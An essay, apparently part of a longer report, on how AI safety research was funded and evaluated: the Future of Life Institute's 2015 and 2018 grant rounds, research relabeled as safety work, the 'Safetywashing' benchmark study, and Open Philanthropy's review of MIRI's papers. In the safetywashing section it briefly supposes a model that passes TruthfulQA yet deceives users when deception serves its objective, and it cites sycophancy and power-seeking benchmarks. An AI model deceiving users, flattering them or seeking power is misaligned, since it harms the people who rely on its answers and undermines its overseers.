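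The computer scientist Ramana Kumar won a grant to work on a related puzzle about trust. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. An inconsistent system of logic can prove any statement, including that a harmful action is safe, so the machine has to show that the logic it shares with its successor is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent system of logic above a certain strength can prove its own consistency. Researchers had found partial workarounds on paper, and Kumar's project was to implement them in proof-checking software.

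IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, won funding with a proposal arguing that this approach was mistaken. Bas Steunebrink's team objected that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into this kind of paradox. The team proposed to let a system change itself in very small, reversible steps, test each change against experience, and keep only those that worked. Reviewers who firmly favored one side would probably not have funded both Kumar and Steunebrink.

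Other projects combined theory and experiment. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley set out to create a mathematical framework for aligning a machine's values with a person's, and then to test methods based on it. The framework treats the machine and the person as players in a cooperative game. Both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's actions.

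Many of the 37 grants fit neither category. They paid for a policy center run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, a summer program for gifted high school students, and studies of autonomous weapons, trading algorithms, legal liability, and tax policy in an automated economy. AI Impacts, a small project that researches when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310 for a year. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher.

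GiveWell reported that the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. This account is useful because Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the rejected proposals, but it comes from an organization that had contributed money and had an advisor on the panel. It also covers only whether the panel favored certain groups of people, and a panel could treat MIRI fairly while undervaluing conceptual proposals from everyone.

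### Papers, workshops and the 2017 assessment

By the end of 2016, the Future of Life Institute was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. The count of peer-reviewed papers is slightly too high, because eight of the 43 publications on the institute's list appear without a journal, conference or workshop. Those eight include several preprints and a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants began. The institute wrote in its annual report that the grants had funded 15 of the 87 workshops.

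The annual report names the responsible grantee for 41 publications, all of which came from 18 of the 37 grantees. Fallenstein's conceptual project at MIRI had the most after the first year, with six. These include the logical induction paper and a proposal for "quantilizers", systems designed not to pursue an objective as hard as they can. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who worked on probabilistic reasoning, and Francesca Rossi, who worked on ethical decision-making, had four each.

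Four of MIRI's six papers, however, are among the eight without a venue. If the institute had counted only peer-reviewed papers, MIRI would have had two, one from a conference and one from a workshop. Counting publications could therefore have worked against agent foundations in this round, but the institute also counted papers that had not been peer reviewed.

Research topics also changed after the awards. The Oxford-Cambridge center won its grant for policy research, but one of its first publications was "Safely Interruptible Agents", a technical paper on how to keep a learning system from taking human interruptions into account when it decides what to do. In this case a policy grant paid for research on corrigibility, so the researchers did not simply move to the easiest measurable work.

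These numbers don't measure how much safer AI became or what the grantees would have published without the money. Established professors write papers every year and can credit a new funder for research they had already planned. The number of workshops is a reasonable sign that people were meeting and talking about the subject, which was one of Open Philanthropy's aims, but a lecture to a general audience counts the same as a week of joint research.

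In its April 2017 update, Open Philanthropy also tried to judge the projects themselves. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition and since joined Open Philanthropy's staff, thought four projects looked particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. It would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy also expected two grants for training programs in reasoning skills to be valuable.

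Dewey had little confidence in these judgments, since nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. The update also leaves most projects unnamed to protect reputations, so readers can't tell whether the best four were experiments, theory or something else. Its standard was growth of the field, so a workshop that introduced a hundred machine learning researchers to safety could rate higher than a theorem that only a dozen people could follow, even if the theorem mattered more in the end.

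About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of them seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This suggests that the panel had not run out of good proposals at $6 million. But the eight are only a rough guide to what Open Philanthropy's money added, because the institute might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Lempel believed that taking part in the competition had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he had spent on it.

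The update also attributes some influence on the wider field to the competition, with varying confidence. One grant supported a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in 2016. The workshop's organizers included Dietterich and two MIRI researchers, and Open Philanthropy thought it had been good for field-building. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. This influence was a success for a funder that wanted to start a field, but it also changed the institute's role. If government agencies and companies were beginning to pay for work on the safety of current systems, the institute had less reason to do so.

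### The 2018 call

The institute made this argument itself when it opened a second competition in December 2017. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), it wrote that the field had grown considerably since 2015, but that many of the new groups and funders were focusing on relatively short-term issues raised by existing machine learning. It saw few resources going to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or learn to do so. It therefore limited the second competition to research on safe and beneficial AGI.

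The 2018 competition turned a preference into a requirement. In 2015, any project that made AI more robust or beneficial had been eligible, even if it didn't qualify for priority. Applicants now had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a "necessary stepping stone" toward making it safe.

The institute kept most of its other rules, including the two stages, the confidential reviews, the panel's ranking, the advice to list deliverables by year and the annual renewals. It also kept all eight criteria and added a ninth, for engaging relevant communities, such as collaborators outside North America and Europe. It dropped the separate grants for policy centers and offered $50,000 to $400,000 per project. It expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and closely related fields, up from about half in 2015.

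In the 2018 competition, 181 teams asked for a total of $47 million, and ten of them shared $2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The success rate was 5.5%, less than half the rate in 2015.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent agent | $276,000 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | What "general" intelligence means and how it relates to risk | $220,000 |
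| James Miller | Guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |
| Owain Evans | Whether people can split complex reasoning into small tasks | $225,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Learning the differing preferences of a mix of people | $250,000 |
| Peter Stone | Teaching robots morality through feedback from human teammates | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | How people cooperate with new partners | $150,000 |
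| Stefano Ermon | Inferring goals from behavior when several agents interact | $100,000 |
| Allan Dafoe | Governance of advanced AI | $276,000 |
| The Anh Han | Game theory of safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |

### Whether naming advanced AI changed the awards

Some of these projects would probably not have won under a call about current systems. Hutter had spent years on a theory called Universal AI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. In his abstract on the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page, he listed what the theory still lacked. Its agent does not model itself reliably, does not explore safely, cannot deal with other agents, and has no well-understood way to receive goals that match human values. The self-modeling problem overlaps with MIRI's work on agents that are part of their world. Safe exploration is one of the five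 accident-style problems, and he proposed to study it with theorems instead of a simulated robot.

Miller, an economist, planned to write a critical guide to utility functions, the mathematical tool economists use to describe what someone wants. He intended to examine arguments such as the claim that machines with very different ultimate goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. The result would be an argument about advanced AI, with no experiments. Hernández-Orallo wanted to settle whether generality should be defined by the tasks a system can do, by its goals or in some other way, before asking how much of it is safe. That is close to deconfusion research, which yearly deliverables should have made especially hard to fund.

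Evans's project is harder to classify because it used an experimental method to study a question that came from a conceptual argument about future systems. It tested Paul Christiano's idea for supervising a machine that is more capable than its supervisor. The supervisor splits a hard question into parts and gives them to copies of the current machine. Developers train a new machine to match the combined answer, then repeat the process with copies of the new machine. The scheme works only if people can divide difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces. Evans could not test this with the AI of 2018, so he proposed using human volunteers in place of the machines.

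Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Miller together received 29% of the money, or 40% if Evans counts as conceptual. The feasibility test, request for deliverables and annual renewals were the same as in 2015. Applicants also had a lower chance of success, and in the model of noisy evaluation a more selective funder should reject conceptual proposals at an even higher rate than legible ones. The conceptual share is therefore evidence that the rules were not a serious obstacle to theory once the topic called for it. The evidence would be stronger if the institute had said how many of the 171 unsuccessful teams proposed conceptual work, because three or four awards would be a poor result if most of them did.

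The new wording had less effect on the rest of the list. Sadigh, Stone, Tenenbaum and Ermon received 35% of the money, for research on how machines learn from people or work with others. None of their abstracts mentions AGI, although they presumably explained the connection in their full proposals. Conn quoted Sadigh as saying that models of human preferences could help build AGI systems that interact safely with people. Almost any research on human preferences could meet the condition this way.

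Ermon and Evans won grants in both rounds, and their proposals give some idea of how individual researchers responded to the calls. Ermon proposed probabilistic reasoning methods with guaranteed accuracy in 2015, and in 2018 he proposed to infer what people value from how they behave in groups. Evans moved from learning the preferences of people who make mistakes to testing a plan for supervising AGI. Both ended up closer to the problem of aligning advanced AI, but two cases are too few to tell whether the call caused this or their interests had changed with the field. Applicants also had an incentive to adjust their descriptions more than their research. The institute said in both calls that it would not fund existing research repackaged to fit, a practice that worried Open Philanthropy more by 2017.

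Perhaps the clearest sign of change between the rounds is that no 2018 winner worked mainly on unfamiliar inputs, harmful side effects or the security of learning systems, all of which the institute had funded in 2015. With only ten awards, some of these gaps could be due to chance. But they match the institute's stated reason for the new focus, which was that other funders had begun to pay for work on the safety of existing systems.

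## Existing research presented as AI safety research

Relabeling means describing research that the researchers would have done anyway in the terms of a new funding call. In April 2017, Open Philanthropy listed it first among the lessons it had drawn from the 2015 competition. It had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed safety but in practice continued the researchers' other work, without trying to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability.

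Open Philanthropy named no examples and gave no count, so it is unknown how much existing research was presented as AI safety research. At least eight of the 37 projects fall outside the groups it singled out as promising or discussed separately. These could include relabeled research as well as genuine safety projects that Open Philanthropy found less promising.

Grants can also pay for work that would have happened anyway, even when nobody relabels it. Open Philanthropy suspected that the money changed little for the grantees from the effective altruism community, who could still describe their work accurately. A grant can also lead to a new project that has little to do with safety. An evaluator therefore has to ask both whether the grant changed the research and whether the research bears on safety.

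### Why an applicant would relabel

The 2015 call was broad enough to cover a lot of existing computer science research. A researcher who changes topic spends months reading, publishes papers later and loses some standing among colleagues in the old field.

Suppose changing topic costs a researcher the equivalent of $150,000, and a grant pays $180,000 over three years, which is about what many of the 2015 winners received. If a proposal that relabels existing work has a one in eight chance of winning, it is worth $22,500 on average. A proposal for new work might have twice the chance, but the winner would keep only $30,000 after the cost of changing topic, so it is worth $7,500 on average. With these odds, relabeling is the better choice unless changing topic costs less than $90,000.

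The size of the grant matters a great deal. For a $500,000 grant, the top of the range the Future of Life Institute first advertised, the relabeled proposal is worth $62,500 and the new work $87,500. The institute later advised finalists to ask for less, which probably made relabeling more attractive.

The institute's rule against repackaged research was hard to enforce because reviewers could not observe what an applicant would have done without the grant. They had a CV and a proposal, and the applicant had an incentive to stress the proposal's connection to safety.

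Relabeling can also skew a portfolio toward larger fields even when reviewers are unbiased, because applicants can only relabel research that already exists. In 2015, far more people worked on machine learning, software verification and probabilistic reasoning than on the questions MIRI studied, so a broad call for proposals would have attracted much more relabeled work from the larger fields. Theorists can also relabel their work, and game theorists and logicians may find it easier than experimenters do, but fewer of them worked close to the subject.

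### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best estimate of these costs comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the NIH. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but a targeted call typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as pediatric brain tumors.

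Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, using a similarity score that gives extra weight to rare topics they share. He then looked at who applied. His data contain about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one pair out of 1,800. In simplified form, his model is:

chance of applying = a × money + b × similarity − c × expected rivals + other factors

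Here a, b and c are positive numbers estimated from the data. If a call is one unit less similar to a scientist's familiar work, the money must rise by b/a to make applying equally attractive. The model has to include rivals because a larger sum attracts more of them, which lowers everyone's chances, so leaving them out would understate the effect of money. In one version, including them raised the estimated effect by about 70%.

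An abstract of the working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of moving a scientist by one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That is a high price for a modest change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is the difference between following that with a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, which would be an unusually close next project, and following it with a DNA vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV, which would be about average.

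In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, written for a more general audience, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity also affected who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

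These figures do not apply directly to AI. Medical scientists often own pieces of laboratory equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, while a machine learning researcher who changes topic may need little more than time. But some of the obstacles Myers describes exist in any field, including specialized knowledge that is no longer useful and a preference for one's own subject. Getting an AI researcher to change topic probably takes less money, but it would have to take much less for $60,000 a year to pay for a real change of direction.

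Narrowing the call is also only a partial remedy. A narrower call excludes more of the work that people are already doing, but it also means that more researchers work on subjects far from its topic, and Myers's results imply that few of them will apply. The institute faced this trade-off in 2018, when it restricted its competition to AGI.

### Did the winners' research change?

Applications show only what scientists promised to do. To find out whether grants changed their research, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more papers than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

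The winners' papers were closer to the call than the losers' papers, which is evidence that winners did not take the money and carry on exactly as before. Some of the difference could still be wording, because the comparison depends on the terms that describe a paper, and grantees have a reason to use the funder's terms. A change in a paper's methods or results would be stronger evidence than a change in its abstract.

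Evaluators could run the same test on AI safety grants if they had a list of the applicants who narrowly missed out. Without one, they can only compare a grantee's papers with that person's own earlier work. That comparison is hard to interpret because many researchers who never applied for a safety grant also changed topics in those years. This is true even for someone like Stefano Ermon, whose proposals moved closer to alignment between the two competitions.

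### Would anyone else have written the paper?

Another way to look for relabeling is to ask whether researchers unconcerned with AI safety would probably have written each paper anyway. If so, a safety funder gains little by paying for it.

One private donor used this test in a review of AI safety groups' 2016 papers. Nearly all of MIRI's work did well, especially agent foundations, because almost nobody else seemed likely to do it. The donor was less enthusiastic about MIRI's plan to spend more time on machine learning, a subject that mainstream researchers could take up, but conceded that they had mostly not done so.

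The donor also read more than 26 papers supported by the 2015 competition and concluded that much of the money had gone to shorter-term research than donors might prefer. Most of the valuable long-term work came from groups such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which donors could support directly. An exception was a paper by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues on getting useful work from a crowd of unreliable contributors. The donor saw no other way to have supported that paper.

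A paper may be irreplaceable because nobody else thinks its question is worth asking, so the test needs a separate judgment of importance. The donor made one, ranking logical induction among the most valuable papers of the year. Replaceability also changes over time. An experiment on side effects that few people would have run in 2015 might have had several willing funders by 2018.

A grant may have been unnecessary even if the paper it funded was irreplaceable. MIRI, for example, might well have produced its papers with money from other donors. To judge whether a grant was necessary, the evaluator needs to know about the grantee's other funding.

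This test favors conceptual work, while a preference for proposals that are easy to evaluate favors accident-style problems. If most machine learning researchers can evaluate a proposal, many of them could often carry it out too. Conceptual work on advanced AI has fewer qualified reviewers, but also fewer people who would do it unprompted. A funder who worried seriously about existing research being relabeled as AI safety therefore had a reason to give conceptual proposals more credit.

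### Does a higher safety score mean a safer system?

Even research that would not have happened without a grant may contribute little to safety. Many advances that make AI systems more capable also raise their scores on the field's standard safety tests, known as benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term for presenting general improvements as progress on safety, and they measure how easily these benchmarks allow it.

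They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, arranging the scores so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

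| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation is of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
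| GCG | It resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behavior and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity section | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse, so general progress was making those problems harder.

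Two of the five accident-style problems from 2016 are scalable oversight and robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Both of the scalable oversight benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked capability. So did ImageNet-A, which tests robustness to unfamiliar conditions with natural photographs that image classifiers find unusually difficult. Its correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.98. But a different robustness test, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image to cause mistakes, had a correlation of −0.42. Knowing that a project is about robustness is therefore not enough to tell whether it contributes to general progress.

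How closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy can depend on its formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If one model answers yes-or-no questions with 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, and another answers with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the first gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, because the score also depends on accuracy. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

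The argument against working on a property that improves as models become more capable is another form of the replaceability test. Truthfulness still matters if it improves with scale, but developers will probably pay for it themselves, so a safety funder can do more good elsewhere. This argument depends on the trend continuing and on the benchmark measuring the property people care about. A model could learn to avoid every misconception in TruthfulQA and still deceive its users when deception served its objective.

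A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and general ability doesn't show that a safety method is useless. Researchers can test a method by comparing one model's scores before and after applying it, which holds most of the model's general ability fixed. Ren and colleagues accept that this works in principle but argue that researchers tend to stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, where later work moved away from early measures that controlled for general ability.

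The correlations are also uncertain. With 26 independent models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.39 in either direction for a conventional test to distinguish it from zero, and these models were not fully independent because several came from the same families. The large correlations are reliable enough, but some of the low ones could really be above 0.40. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models and only later come to track it.

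Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, alongside companies' public relations and a habit of treating anything by well-known safety researchers as safety research. They argue that researchers have an incentive to frame advances in capability as safety work, but offer no data on how many do so, in grant applications or elsewhere. The third source suggests that established safety groups can benefit as much as newcomers from having their work loosely labeled as safety research.

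Conceptual work presents a different difficulty because it usually has no benchmark score to compare with capability. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning safety research and argue that empirical measurement should replace it. They allow that speculation can help identify possible failures, citing corrigibility as an example. Their results support the narrower conclusion that plausible arguments are an unreliable way to predict which benchmarks will track capability. They did not test whether conceptual research had produced useful definitions or identified problems that experimenters later studied.

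A funder who required every project to show a safety improvement separate from any gain in capability would screen out some machine learning research relabeled as safety work. The same rule would also exclude most conceptual work, however original, and so favor measurable problems.

### Relabeling as a first step

Funders had a reason to tolerate some relabeling. A researcher who describes an existing project as safety research has to read about the subject, explain the connection and perhaps attend a workshop, and their next project may then be a real contribution. In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy thought the competition had helped by prompting AI researchers in adjacent fields to consider what they might do on safety, making the subject more legitimate, and opening lines of research that others might build on. It was unsure how large these benefits were, and thought its own money had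 added relatively little to them because the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

Myers's results give this defense some support, since NIH winners did move toward the topics of the calls. But if the effect of an AI safety grant faded as quickly as the one Myers found, most of the researchers it drew in during 2015 would have returned to their earlier directions by about 2020 unless they found further support. Ermon received a second grant in 2018, for work closer to alignment. His case fits the defense better than that of Owain Evans, who was already studying how machines could learn human preferences when he won his first grant. But grantees who return to their old subjects attract less notice than those who stay, so a few examples of people who stayed are weak evidence of how often grantees do.

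The defense would not require a very high rate of lasting change. If a relabeled grant costs $180,000 and one in ten leads a researcher to make a lasting change, each change costs $1.8 million, less than half of the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30% change among medical scientists. The costs would be equal at a rate of about one in 22. But if changing topic is much cheaper in AI than in medicine, relabeled grants would have to succeed more often to be worth the money, and a funder might do better to pay researchers openly for the time it takes to learn a new subject. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

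## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Hardly anyone outside MIRI was doing agent foundations research in 2016, so few people were qualified to judge its quality. Open Philanthropy made an unusual effort to evaluate it. The two organizations published most of the record of that evaluation, including anonymous reviews, MIRI's forecasts of what the reviewers would say, and the reasons for the grant that followed. This is the best-documented case of peer review of conceptual alignment work in these years.

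### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought were especially noteworthy. All five belonged to what it called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff so that it could judge what an additional researcher might contribute. This also excluded older papers that one of Open Philanthropy's own advisors might have helped write.

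Four technical advisors, working AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy's staff on the merit of grants, took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outsiders, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Three of the papers had two outside reviewers each. The fourth had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. (That makes seven outside reviews, one fewer than the number of outsiders.)

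The fifth result was logical induction, the market-based theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, who each wrote a review.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. When the reviews were in, he and the advisors met for a day-long discussion with Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

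Open Philanthropy asked the two groups different questions. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reproduced an email from Beckstead that explains the division.

| Question | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the argument reasonable? | Outside reviewers |
| Are the results new? | Outside reviewers |
| How hard were they to get? | Outside reviewers |
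| Do they improve understanding of the topic, such as reasoning with limited time to calculate? | Outside reviewers |
| How much progress do they make on MIRI's agenda, whatever the agenda is worth? | Advisors |
| Would more results like these help with AI risk? | Advisors |

The division made sense, because a logician can check a proof without having an opinion about superintelligence. But it left only four people to judge the question that mattered most to the funder. One critic later pointed out that all four had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it. They may have shared some errors, which averaging their opinions would not remove.

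### What the papers did

The theorem-proving paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, led to the project for which Kumar won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2015. The paper concerns the same question of how a machine can rely on its successor's proofs. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent logic from proving its own consistency, but allows it to prove the consistency of a slightly weaker logic.

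Fallenstein and Kumar used this to build a hierarchy of systems, in which each level assumes the existence of one more infinite set of a certain enormous size than the level below. A system that assumes four such sets can show that anything provable from three of them is true. A program that starts at level three can therefore approve a successor at level two, which can approve one at level one, until the levels run out. One advisor gave the example of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. The paper's main achievement was a working implementation in HOL, a general-purpose logic that proof-checking software uses.

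"Inductive Coherence", which MIRI had earlier called "Uniform Coherence", is about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. A reasoner may not know a distant digit of π but still know that it cannot be both a 3 and a 7. The reasoner's probabilities for the digit being a 3 and for it being a 7 should then add up to at most 1. The paper gives a method for assigning probabilities that fit logical relationships of this kind.

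Its companion, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning from patterns, such as the fact that 3 and 7 turn up equally often among the digits seen so far. This is difficult when some answers arrive very late. Standard methods weight forecasters by their record. Suppose a single coin toss settles a million questions in a row. A forecaster who always says "heads" will be right a million times or wrong a million times, and after a lucky toss the method will count one success as a million. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this mistake under strong assumptions.

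Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither of these papers was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in them because the simplest way of getting one ability ruled out the simplest way of getting the other. MIRI (2016) wrote that the pair had led directly to logical induction, which has both abilities. The outside reviewers saw the papers separately and never saw the result that combined them.

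### The verdicts

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-proving paper. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and recommended funding more such work, but also noted that the two had not yet tried their method on a self-updating program.

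The other papers did less well. One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" liked the general area but was unexcited by the problems MIRI had chosen, and admitted to not having read MIRI's other papers very carefully. The second said the importance of the results was largely subjective. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought it added very little to existing knowledge. The other found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected that MIRI could fix them with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The fourth paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, got very mixed reviews.

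According to Open Philanthropy's summary of its advisors' views, an intelligent graduate student working without supervision might produce as much work as the selected papers contained in one to three years, and a supervised student would do substantially better. This is a harsh judgment on an institute that employed several researchers, though the selected papers were only part of what MIRI had produced.

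The advisors generally did not think that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial to reducing the risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They disagreed about the theorem-proving paper. One advisor thought it about as promising as other safety proposals, including those sent to the Future of Life Institute. This advisor found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible, but thought the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held. The second advisor rated the paper less promising than safety proposals usually are.

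An advisor's comments on "Inductive Coherence" give the clearest evidence of a preference for measurable problems. The advisor's example of good research in the area was work on a fault in Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the value of each possible action and relies on the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worthless and each estimate is off by a random amount, as likely to be too high as too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, so the system will overestimate the value of its best action. A newer version reduces this error by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, and experimenters had already shown that it improved performance.

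Soares did not object to research of that kind. He thought mainstream machine learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would leave alone. A funder can accept this replaceability argument without thinking that MIRI chose its own problems well.

The same advisor also argued that "Inductive Coherence", a conceptual paper, had formalized the wrong property. This objection does not depend on a preference for experiments or a misunderstanding of the paper. "Inductive Coherence" describes what a reasoner will eventually get right. Before then, the reasoner could be certain of something it had never proved, provided that it corrected itself after enough further calculation. The advisor suggested that a reasoner that missed the pattern altogether but represented its uncertainty accurately might be safer.

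### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After the review, it gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August 2016. Staff felt they could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose an amount that would signal their attitude accurately and was similar to what they expected to offer strong academic researchers.

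Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. It doubted its own assessment, because MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to judge the work were hard to find. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be very valuable, particularly as traditional funders were unlikely to do so.

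Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI because it wanted a diversity of approaches. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were unusually likely and general safety measures unusually hard to devise. Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail, and it thought MIRI might be well suited to that. It also hoped that MIRI's new machine learning agenda, announced in May 2016, would produce stronger work.

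Open Philanthropy's advisors and decision-makers also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth, as early as 2001, about the problem of giving machines the right values. Part of the grant paid for the time that senior staff had spent on the review. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

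Hardly any of these reasons depended on the reviewers' comments on the papers. This fits the model of noisy evaluation, in which a funder that cannot learn much from a proposal relies on what it knows about the applicant. MIRI had existed since 2000 and had years of informal contact with Open Philanthropy's staff. A newcomer who submitted the same five papers would probably have received no funding.

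The conditions for future funding also favored work that outsiders could easily assess. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but a year after that it would probably want a more convincing argument that the research mattered, and one that outsiders could assess more easily. Strong work on the machine learning agenda or another new benefit might also be enough. MIRI could meet these conditions without doing any experiments. But if it stayed with agent foundations and had nothing else to show, it would have to make the value of that work easier for outsiders to see.

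Publishing such a critical assessment risked making other donors give less. MIRI's public fundraiser that autumn, its only one of 2016, raised $589,248, short of its $750,000 goal and well below the roughly $960,000 raised by its two fundraisers in 2015. One critic of MIRI thought Open Philanthropy's report might have put donors off, but donations in November and December made up the shortfall.

### What MIRI predicted

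Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities that outside reviewers would think each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |
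| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Theorem-proving paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Praised |

Soares's forecasts were fairly good. He correctly predicted that reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications. He gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of a good review, and it got one. But if his probabilities were right and the papers were independent, there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the four would get a good review. He was more clearly wrong when he said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps wrote that the result's validity could not be established, which is just short of calling it incorrect.

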